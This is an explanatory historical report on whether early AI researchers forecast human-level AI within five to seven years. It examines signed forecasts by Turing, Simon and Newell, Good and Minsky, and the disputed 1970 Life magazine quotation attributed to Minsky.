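# Did AI Researchers Ever Predict Human-Level AI Within Five to Seven Years?

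## What counts as a short-horizon forecast of human-level AI

Some founders of artificial intelligence (AI) hoped to build a machine with the whole range of human mental ability. A story has since grown up that AI researchers promised such a machine within a few years, failed to produce one, and then made the same promise again. People who tell the story give different numbers of years, including "five to seven." Nobody seems to have traced that exact wording to a researcher, so it works best as a range to test real statements against.

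People mostly tell the story to make a point about the present. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) describes the argument that because AI has been overhyped before, today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* (2021) draws on a list of old predictions that the business scholars Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith compiled for Slate. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made a version of the argument in April 2026. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that human-like intelligence is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because for 70 years it always has been.

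LeCun's argument would work just as well with failed twenty-year forecasts, since those also show people underestimating the problem. The length of the deadline matters for a different reason. If researchers have always said "five years", then hearing it today tells a listener nothing, because they would have said it anyway. If earlier researchers mostly said twenty years, or fifty, or gave no date, then a crop of five-year forecasts is a change, and somebody ought to explain it. (The new forecasts could still be wrong.)

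Whether any AI researcher ever made such a forecast is a separate question from whether such forecasts were common. One good case is enough to settle the first question. If a working researcher signed a paper in 1960 giving better-than-even odds of human-level AI by 1966, the answer is yes, whatever that person's colleagues thought. The second question requires counts or samples, such as a survey in which a whole group answers the same question, because a collection of quotations doesn't show how many researchers made no such forecast. Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would reach human level, and suspects that the doubters had less reason to write about it. That would be a selection effect, in which some forecasts are more likely than others to be published or remembered.

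### The field since 1956

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Histories usually start the field with that project. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the whole idea of artificial intelligence, argues that the phrase was marketing from the start. According to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy needed one name for a varied set of research problems, and some distance from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics.

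Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Around 1973 DARPA, the American defence research agency, reduced its AI funding, and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Some histories call this the first "AI winter", but others disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates a boom from 1975. The histories agree that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the goal of general AI was.

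The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. A system named R1 configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was almost entirely about useful narrow products rather than human-level machines, though he admits the evidence is mixed. If he is right, the decade may have produced few short-horizon forecasts of human-level AI despite the hype. Senior researchers were already worried about inflated expectations, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 as a warning.

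After 2000, a fairly small community returned to the original goal under a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The larger advance came from neural networks, which LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had rebranded as "deep learning". LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, trace its progress from speech recognition to image recognition from about 2013, and then to the work on language that produced the transformer. The transformer is the network design behind large language models, which learn by predicting text and now dominate the field. According to Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, people usually tell this history as a long preamble followed by a revolution from around 2012. A history of forecasts needs to cover the preamble in detail, because most of the famous quotations come from it.

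### What the words mean

Human-level AI means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work an average adult can do. "Strong AI" means the same thing here, although the philosopher John Searle used the phrase for a machine that has a mind. Even if a machine could do all of an accountant's work, that would not settle whether it has a mind.

The term AGI, which names roughly the same goal, spread after 2002. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, prefer it to "AI", which they consider more ambiguous. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think it has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their own finances or ideology. They quote OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". LeCun told Manyika that "what people really mean by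 AGI is human-level AI". He dislikes the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised.

These differences can move a forecast by years. The OpenAI definition sets a higher bar than matching an average adult, because the machine has to outperform people, but also a lower one, because it may fail at some paid work and at anything nobody pays for. A date for "AGI" is therefore hard to interpret without the speaker's definition.

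The forecast horizon is the number of years from the day a forecast is made to the date it names. A short-horizon forecast has a horizon of ten years or less, and this report focuses mainly on five to seven years. A forecaster's median date is the year by which that person gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. A group's median date is the middle of its members' answers. An endorsement is a researcher's own statement that human-level AI is more likely than not by some date, so a researcher who gives it a 10% chance within five years has not endorsed a five-year forecast.

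Researchers rarely state their predictions in this form. *AI timeline predictions*, an account of 257 predictions made from Alan Turing's time onward, says that 95 of them could be "construed" as giving a timeline for human-level AI. Very few of the 95 named a year with a 50% chance. Some gave ranges, and some concerned child-like machines, or machines far above human level. *How We're Predicting AI*, a paper based on the same collection, assigns each of the 95 a single "median AI" date. These dates are reasonable for drawing a graph, but they are a poor guide to what any one person had committed to, which has to be checked in the original words.

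### Five checks

The first thing to check about a quoted forecast is whether the person who made it did AI research, because claims about what "they always said" can easily mix researchers with futurists and everyone else. Hanna and Bender quote Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment group SoftBank, saying in January 2025 that AGI "is coming very, very soon". Son is an investor, so his remark is no evidence about researchers, and he gave no date. The check is not about who forecasts better. Armstrong and colleagues saw no difference between the timelines of experts and non-experts. However, *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reports that the expert and non-expert labels behind such a comparison were badly muddled. AI Impacts drew its own graph with separate groups for AI researchers, AGI researchers,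 futurists and everyone else, and thought the groups looked fairly different.

The forecast must also be about human-level AI, not a single skill. An article in The Wire Science starts its list of failures with a team from Georgetown University and IBM, who predicted in 1954 that translation programs would be perfected in three to five years. They were researchers who set a short deadline and were wrong, but their prediction was about translation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, includes two other narrow forecasts under the heading "AGI". One is a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The other is a 2015 remark by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, about his son not needing a driving licence at sixteen. There is some reason to include the chess forecast,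 since Muehlhauser cites a history in which early researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellect. But that belief was not part of the forecast, and Simon and Newell might have put a different date on the larger goal.

The horizon is usually the predicted date minus the date of the forecast. Simon's 1960s prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do appears in both of those lists, but its deadline is twenty years, twice the limit for a short horizon. Ranges are harder to classify. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years", a quotation Muehlhauser tracked down. It would be absurd to call this a five-year forecast, even though the range begins inside the five-to-seven-year band.

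How strongly a speaker commits to a date is the detail most easily lost when a forecast is repeated. The speaker may call the date possible, likely or certain, or make it conditional on something else. The verb "predict" hides these differences. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that one person "predicts" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. In his Brown lecture, LeCun said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path towards human intelligence", and he added that they would not be there yet. A summary that kept only "human intelligence" and the five years would make this sceptical remark look like an optimistic forecast. Goals can also be mistaken for forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts as falsified a 2016 statement by Mark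 Zuckerberg that begins "One of our goals for the next five to ten years", but a company can have a goal without thinking it likely to succeed.

The last consideration is the source, which may be a signed text, a recording, a private letter, a press quotation or somebody's later memory. These are listed roughly from most to least reliable as evidence of what the person said, although a private letter may be franker than a signed paper about what the person believed. A forecast known only because someone else reported it is an attributed forecast. The most famous short deadline, the "three to eight years" that Life magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, is an example. Armstrong and colleagues advise readers to go by the prediction as written at the time and to ignore the author's later explanations, because people unconsciously revise their memories to make their predictions seem right. Secondary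 accounts need the same suspicion, since Muehlhauser checked the originals of many published forecasts and often found that they differed from the versions in circulation.

### An invented example

Suppose a newspaper in 1965 quotes the head of an AI laboratory: "We could have it in five years with enough money." The speaker is a researcher, so the quotation passes the first check. The meaning of "it" depends on the previous sentence of the interview, which may have been about translation, but suppose it was about a machine with general human ability. Strictly, the five years begin when the money arrives, and the speaker has not said when that will be. The source is a press quotation, so the wording may be the reporter's.

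The real difficulty is commitment. "With enough money" makes this a conditional forecast, and Armstrong and colleagues would class it as a plan: a claim that if someone carries out a certain programme, it will reach its goal. To get from there to an endorsement takes more numbers. Write M for the money arriving at once and H for human-level AI within five years. Then

P(H) = P(H given M) × P(M) + P(H given no M) × P(no M).

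Suppose the laboratory head thinks the plan has a 60% chance of success if funded, a 5% chance if not, and a 30% chance of getting the funds. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 22%. So someone who believes in the plan can still think it will probably miss the five-year date. The word "could" doesn't even imply the 60% chance, only that success is possible.

The statement still carries some risk for the laboratory head, because it would count against their judgement if the full sum arrived and five years passed without results. They also have a motive for making it, since they would receive the money. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

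### Always, or never?

LeCun comes close to saying "always". According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a summary of his debate with the physicist Adam Brown, he described three generations of hype that wrongly claimed human-level intelligence was imminent. The summary's first case is the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon built in the 1950s. In LeCun's fuller account to Manyika, the claim was that a machine could solve any problem that people could state as a search, provided it had a way to check the answers. The search usually turned out to be far too large to carry out. The claim about generality is grand, but it has no date, so it fails the third check and the others don't need to be applied.

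The claim that AI researchers never predicted human-level AI within five to seven years is harder to find, and perhaps nobody holds it. The closest is AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, which grants that early predictions are "renowned for being absurdly optimistic" but cites a 1972 survey of computer scientists whose answers were not especially optimistic. The survey is evidence of what researchers commonly thought, and a few could still have named a very early date. If any did, they are most likely to be found among the founders, who wrote a good deal under their own names.

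## Signed papers and recorded talks by the field's founders, 1950–1973

The earliest of these forecasts came from the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. He described an "imitation game", in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and then decides which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of deciding correctly after five minutes of questions.

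The target is lower than it may sound. Turing's judges would still pick out the machine more often than if they tossed a coin, and a program could meet the target in a five-minute conversation yet be useless at most office jobs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Turing believed a machine could think as well as a human by 2000. Turing may well have hoped for that, but the only machine ability he put a date on was playing the game. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and predicted only that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting an argument.

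Turing was unusually specific about what the job required. He thought it needed storage for about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day, and Brooks reports that he estimated the labour at sixty people working for fifty years. He was much vaguer about when machines might outthink people. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as saying that this, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

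### Ten years for chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set much shorter deadlines. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text, a joint product of the two men, came out the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts, including four predictions for the next ten years:

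- A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

These are firm forecasts, and the only hedge concerns the rules of chess. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, if one counts to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Some people who knew the game doubted it from the start. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who had read about the program behind the forecast, and laughed. (The same recollection puts the talk in 1956, so it is a memory from some time afterwards.)

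A few lines after their ten-year predictions, Simon and Newell wrote that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has tackled. Muehlhauser finds this sentence unclear and, reading it beside the ten-year predictions, takes it to mean the next few decades. An audience that had just heard four ten-year deadlines might easily have assumed ten years here too. But Simon and Newell gave no date for this prediction, though they were plainly willing to date the others, presumably because they thought it would take longer or had no idea how long it would take.

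### Good's four forecasts

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, named more dates than anyone else. He gave the first in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), based on a lecture at IBM in December 1958. He guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. By "really useful" he meant near or above human level, because he doubted that a mechanical brain would be much use until it was nearly good enough to design a better one.

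Good attached a condition. The range applied only if somebody built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Write S for success within a hundred years and T for success within twenty. T cannot happen without S, so

P(T) = P(T given S) × P(S).

If twenty years was Good's middle guess, P(T given S) is 50%. If "odds on" meant 70%, P(T) is then 35%, and he would have given even odds at about 25 years, assuming the factor of 1½ is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. On the same assumptions, he would have given the machine about a 3% chance of arriving within ten years and well under 1% within seven. Good never stated these assumptions, and other choices would change the numbers somewhat, but only a very odd choice would turn his guess into a short-horizon forecast.

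Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) named a single year, 1978, which was sixteen years away. He guessed that by then people would have built a machine with the potential of a "baby Newton", educated it and asked it to design its successor, and that science would be advancing explosively. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but that only the last million involved human forms, so the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He introduced the date with "For what it is worth" and added that machines might have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely that they did not. The year 1978 is also twenty years after the IBM lecture, so his predicted date had not changed.

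Good's best-known forecast is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963, amended in 1964 and published in 1965. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a horizon of up to 35 years. This is the only one of his four forecasts that he worded as an endorsement in the strict sense. The target is above human level, but lowering it would not bring the date forward much, because he thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

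A guess of 1978 and better-than-even odds by 2000 are compatible, but Good seems to have become more cautious. In the same paper he expected the feats of people and computers working closely together "by say 1980" to attract large grants for further development, an odd thing to write if he still expected the machine itself in 1978. In Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he referred to an argument that the machine would arrive within a few decades. Muehlhauser quotes the figure from that paper as "c. 1994 ± 10", which was 24 years away, with a range of 14 to 34, and sixteen years later than the date Good had guessed eight years earlier.

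### Minsky's two statements

Marvin Minsky named no year in either of the 1960s forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. He said "may", so he was describing a possibility. Minsky was 33 at the time and lived until 2016, so in his case "our lifetime" lasted another 55 years.

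Minsky was much firmer in 1967. He was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation usually means twenty to thirty years, which gives a date between 1987 and 1997. "Few compartments" allows some exceptions, but this is close to a forecast of human-level AI, made without much hedging.

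| Forecast | Target | Date named | Horizon in years | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Average judge right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | About 50 | "I believe" |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Chess title, new theorem, admired music, psychology as programs | 1967 | 10 | Flat prediction |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | The whole range of problems people have tackled | "Visible future" | None given | Flat prediction |
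| Good, 1959 | "Really useful" artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 | Guess, conditional on success within a century |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines above people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Open, probably decades | "May" |
| Good, 1962 | Genius-level machine and an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 | Guess, "for what it is worth" |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the century | Up to 35 | More likely than not |
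| Minsky, 1967 | Nearly all compartments of intellect | "Within a generation" | Roughly 20 to 30 | "I am convinced" |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 | Central estimate with a range |

### Which deadlines were short

Only Simon and Newell's four predictions fall within ten years, and each of those concerns one skill or one academic discipline. Where a founder put a number on something like human-level AI, the central figure is sixteen years or more, and no range starts below thirteen. Simon's sentence of 1960 about machines doing any work a man can do, with its twenty years, fits in with the rest. (The pattern doesn't run the other way, since Turing allowed fifty years for a fairly limited test.)

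The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported another twenty-year estimate in his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Licklider wrote that an Air Force study group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Licklider's five-year figure was for developing a close working partnership between people and computers.

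Some other statements come closer to being counterexamples. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early type of neural network called the perceptron, wrote that the ancient problem of how the nervous system functions was "about to yield" to theory. He evidently expected progress soon, but he was talking about understanding the brain, and he gave no number of years. Newquist wrote in a 1994 history, quoted by Muehlhauser, that most early researchers expected to find out how humans think "within a matter of years". This is a historian's summary, and it is also about explaining the mind.

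Minsky went further than anyone else in one respect, by suggesting in 1961 that a computer that already existed, the IBM 704, might be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. That would mean there was no need to wait for a better processor. But he prefaced the remark with "Although I doubt it", and nobody had the necessary programs. According to a later, second-hand report, John McCarthy started his Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, though this is a recollection of a goal rather than a recorded prediction.

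These signed papers and talks contain no forecast of human-level AI within five to seven years, or even within ten. But the sample is small, and four of the table's nine rows are from Good, who was more of a mathematician than an AI researcher. Apart from him, only Turing (fifty years) and Simon and Newell (ten years) stated a horizon in years. A counterexample could still turn up, because Muehlhauser found several forecasts missing from the collection he was checking and suspects that further reading would uncover many more.

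### What the optimists had seen

Sixteen or twenty years was still far too short, though the people making these forecasts were able. Simon and Newell argued from programs that already ran. Until then, computers had mostly worked on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are different. In Simon and Newell's example, someone drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words. The new programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one, and Simon and Newell thought these would let computers work on less structured problems.

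They pointed to several examples. A program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw discovered proofs of mathematical theorems, and another learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A. One computer was designing small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music. The speech, as excerpted in Conversable Economist, also includes a warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

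The optimists needed a further assumption to get from a handful of programs to a whole mind, and some of them believed that chess held the core of human intellect. According to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 history, which Muehlhauser quotes, they expected to isolate a few great principles in chess and then apply them to other things. For anyone who believed this, a ten-year forecast for chess was also a forecast for the hardest part of general intelligence, but not for human-level AI, because researchers would still have to apply the principles afterwards.

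Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw the flaw in hindsight: many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play chess badly. Good made the smaller claim that chess programs shed light on artificial intelligence without being too difficult to write. He also suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that a machine could not beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap.

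Armstrong and colleagues offer a broader explanation of the founders' confidence. Computers were already doing complicated mathematics that only very impressive people had been able to do. If tasks that were easier for people were also easier for machines, understanding ordinary English should have been well within reach. Researchers had not yet learned that tasks people find easy are often harder to program than tasks they find difficult. The founders had also often succeeded by making a simple model of a complex problem and then improving the model.

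This reconstruction is somewhat subjective, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, but it makes the optimism look less foolish. They also point to an assumption that people could have questioned at the time. The IBM 701, an important computer of the early 1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory, and Turing had asked for more than 13,000 times as much. Anyone who expected intelligence from machines like the 701 was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

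### Shannon, Pierce and Dreyfus

Claude Shannon, who signed the Dartmouth proposal, agreed at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain. But imitating another machine is slow and requires an exact description of that machine, which nobody had for the brain. The two also seemed to work very differently. A computer took one small step at a time, and a single wrong connection would usually cause errors, whereas a brain appeared to do many things at once, with partly random wiring, and could lose many parts without breaking down completely.

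Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components did a job together and no single component had an identifiable function. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent for lack of ideas, though suitable components would almost certainly exist within a decade.

He had not changed his mind much by 1963, when he compared AI research to drilling for oil, with many dry holes and a few gushers. Over the next ten or twenty years, he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming but nothing very spectacular from artificial neural networks, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought a takeover by smarter machines was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

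Shannon and Good both knew that the brain has billions of neurons and expected electronic components to improve quickly. Shannon objected that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them. Good thought that perhaps nobody needed to know, because a designer could start with partly random connections and let reward and punishment strengthen the useful ones, as in training a child. His approach was closer to the method that eventually worked, though Shannon had a much better idea of how long it would take.

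John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, also spoke in the 1961 discussion and began by saying that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", because Pierce treated the machines and habits of the day as fixed. Pierce answered him point by point and said he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered some bets, including one that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, but he gave no dates. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

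The most substantial early attack was "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, Dreyfus saw a repeated pattern in AI of early success, then lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that decent chess programs were still a long way off. His reasons were that human language is full of ambiguity, that people depend heavily on context, and that they recognise objects by unconscious processes, which are therefore hard to turn into rules.

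Histories of AI disagree about Dreyfus. Some gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was a badly informed critic whom researchers were right to ignore. After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar view, and find it striking that an outsider did so much better than the experts.

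Dreyfus made himself easy to dismiss. He compared his opponents to alchemists and often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, according to Muehlhauser, he meant a computer running the programs of that period. Taken literally, some of those claims have proved false, because digital computers now handle ambiguous language well. But researchers rarely answered his arguments, and when they did, they often misrepresented them.

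Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly spent with enthusiasts such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their optimism. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have ended up closer to Shannon's and Pierce's views. His guess is weak evidence because he knows how the predictions turned out, but it fits the fact that Pierce, an outsider with no special knowledge, maintained his position against two of the leading optimists.

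In the 1961 discussion, neither Shannon nor Pierce proposed a date of his own for human-level AI. Most early AI papers contain no such date either. Brooks writes that the people who worked for years on small problems, such as stacking simulated blocks, wanted to make progress towards human-level intelligence but did not think it was just around the corner. He wrote this decades later, in an essay against excitement about AGI, so it is weak evidence of what any particular researcher expected in 1965. Researchers who gave no date were not necessarily doubters. Simon and Newell gave none for general ability, and they were among the most optimistic people in the field.

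## The 1970 Life magazine quotation attributed to Marvin Minsky

A famous prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI, covers the five-to-seven-year range, but it comes from a magazine article by someone else. On 20 November 1970, Life published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him, "with quiet certitude", that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being".

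Darrach quoted Minsky as explaining that he meant a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would start to educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

If Minsky said this and meant it, at least one leading AI researcher did predict human-level AI within about five to seven years. The target is very clear, and the wording is firm ("will"). The predicted range runs from late 1973 to late 1978, with a midpoint five and a half years after the article. Nothing in the founders' signed papers is close to this prediction, so the popular story about five-year promises depends heavily on this one paragraph. But Darrach is the only source for the quotation, and Minsky denied having said it.

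### The rest of the article

Darrach wrote that he briefly believed the forecast, then smiled nervously, as if a clever piece of science fiction had fooled him. He checked it with other people working on AI. Many called the timetable "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common remark. But he reported that they all agreed such a machine would exist, and that it might bring a third industrial revolution and wipe out war and poverty.

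Later in the article, Darrach briefly mentioned some sceptics. Many computer scientists thought that people who talked about computer autonomy were indulging in "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach described this group as mostly hardware engineers, preoccupied with the mechanical workings of their machines. Other experts took autonomy seriously but doubted that circuitry would ever capture the finer processes of the human mind. A reader who believed the whole article would still have learned that many of Minsky's colleagues thought his dates were too early.

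The article also gives some idea of how far off the machine was. Shakey could understand about 100 words of written English. That autumn Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on the problem of learning by trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

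If the quotation is accurate, Minsky thought a machine might be reading Shakespeare as early as about a year after the nursery-rhyme project was due to end. That seems a strange thing for the project's co-leader to expect, though an optimist might have thought that a machine could do the rest by itself once it had learned how to learn.

### Minsky's denial

Minsky seems to have objected as soon as the article appeared. Muehlhauser quotes two histories of AI that describe his response. Daniel Crevier wrote in 1993 that Minsky "vehemently denied having made" the statement when he saw it in print, and that he issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck wrote that he produced "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him".

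McCorduck refers to quotations in the plural, so it is unclear which ones Minsky denied, and he might have wanted to disown several. According to Darrach, Minsky also complained that he had warned the people in the Pentagon who paid for most AI research "again and again" that the field was getting into dangerous country, and that they didn't seem to understand. Minsky might well have written an angry letter about that remark, whether or not he had made it. Crevier, however, ties the denial specifically to the three-to-eight-year forecast.

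The rebuttal would be the best evidence, but no published copy seems to exist. Muehlhauser ended his study by asking, among other open questions, whether anyone still had a copy and what it contained. Nobody appears to have produced one since, though one may survive in somebody's papers. If Minsky wrote that he had told Darrach "thirty years", or that he had been joking, that would mean something quite different from a claim that the subject never came up.

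Minsky later said, in a 1997 interview for David Stork's book about HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, that the quotation was "made up". He said he had believed in "realism", and illustrated this with John McCarthy's comment that, with really hard work, an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years".

This is hard to reconcile with his 1967 forecast of success within a generation. If a generation is at most thirty years, that forecast excludes more than nine-tenths of the range from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser also found no record of Minsky using McCarthy's line before 1981. The interview is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky expected in 1970. If he misremembered his own views, he may have misremembered the conversation too.

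The opening chapter of the same book, reposted as *HAL Origins*, summarises his view of what went wrong in AI. He thought early progress was so good that researchers became overconfident and moved on too soon to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition. The summary doesn't make clear whether he included himself among the overconfident.

Minsky's 1970 denial is harder to dismiss because the earliest predicted date was still three years off, so he had no failed prediction to explain away. If he had really expected human-level AI by 1978, he could have complained about the rest of the article and let the forecast stand. Even if the denial was dishonest, it would suggest he didn't want to defend those dates in front of his colleagues.

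### A demonstration that may never have happened

Much of the case against the quotation is about Darrach's reliability. He opened his article with a young scientist typing an order for Shakey to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into one room after another and finds the block in the fourth. The platform is too high for its wheels, so the robot fetches a ramp, nudges it straight, drives up and pushes the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised Shakey was "thinking the same thing I am thinking".

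Bert Raphael, whom Darrach named as one of the project's three heads, told McCorduck that Darrach had never seen any of this. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Raphael said the team was switching computers the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". He added that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

Other recollections support part of Raphael's story. In *Shakey* (2017), by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, Peter Hart of the Shakey team writes that the team moved to a more powerful computer in 1970 and began rewriting much of the robot's software around the same time. Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on AI at Stanford University, remembers Shakey as slow and laborious. He thinks it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total during the entire experiment. At the four miles an hour Darrach gave, Shakey would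 have covered a kilometre in less than ten minutes.

Darrach didn't invent the task, though. SRI had photographs from October 1969, more than a year before the article came out, of Shakey using a ramp to get at a block. Darrach was also right that the robot used the baseboards to find its way. Hart explains that the team chose dark baseboards so the camera could see them, and used them to correct errors in Shakey's estimate of its position. If Raphael was telling the truth, Darrach heard about a real experiment, or saw pictures of it, and then wrote as though he had been there.

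This damages his credibility as the only witness to the conversation, but it doesn't show that he made up events from nothing. If he treated his interview with Minsky the way he treated the ramp experiment, he dramatized something Minsky really said.

Darrach also made plainer mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelling the robot's name throughout. He claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth. Crevier commented that the robot could barely negotiate straight corridors. Getting Turing's name wrong is carelessness rather than fabrication, but a careless reporter could still have written down the wrong number of years or missed the sentence that qualified it.

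Some people in the field have judged the article more harshly than others. McCorduck reported that the AI community felt it was the victim of "outright lies". Hart writes only that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". *Shakey the Robot*, SRI's own page about the project, still mentions that Life called the robot the "first electronic person".

### Reasons to think Minsky said something similar

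Minsky's signed statements of 1961 and 1967 show that he was an optimist, and they make it believable that he spoke to a reporter about machines matching people. They give less support to the dates in the Life quotation. A generation from 1967 ends in about 1987 at the earliest, nine years after the last date in the quotation, so he would have had to shorten his timetable drastically in three years. There is no other known evidence that he did.

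The quotation is also oddly specific. Greasing a car and having a fight sound like examples from someone talking off the cuff, rather than from a writer trying to make a machine sound grand. But Darrach could write this way himself, and he called part of the robot a "metallic whangdoodle".

The end of the quotation, in which the machine educates itself and soon surpasses everyone, resembles the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had been writing about since 1959. Minsky could easily have brought up the idea, but so could any of the several other AI researchers Darrach interviewed.

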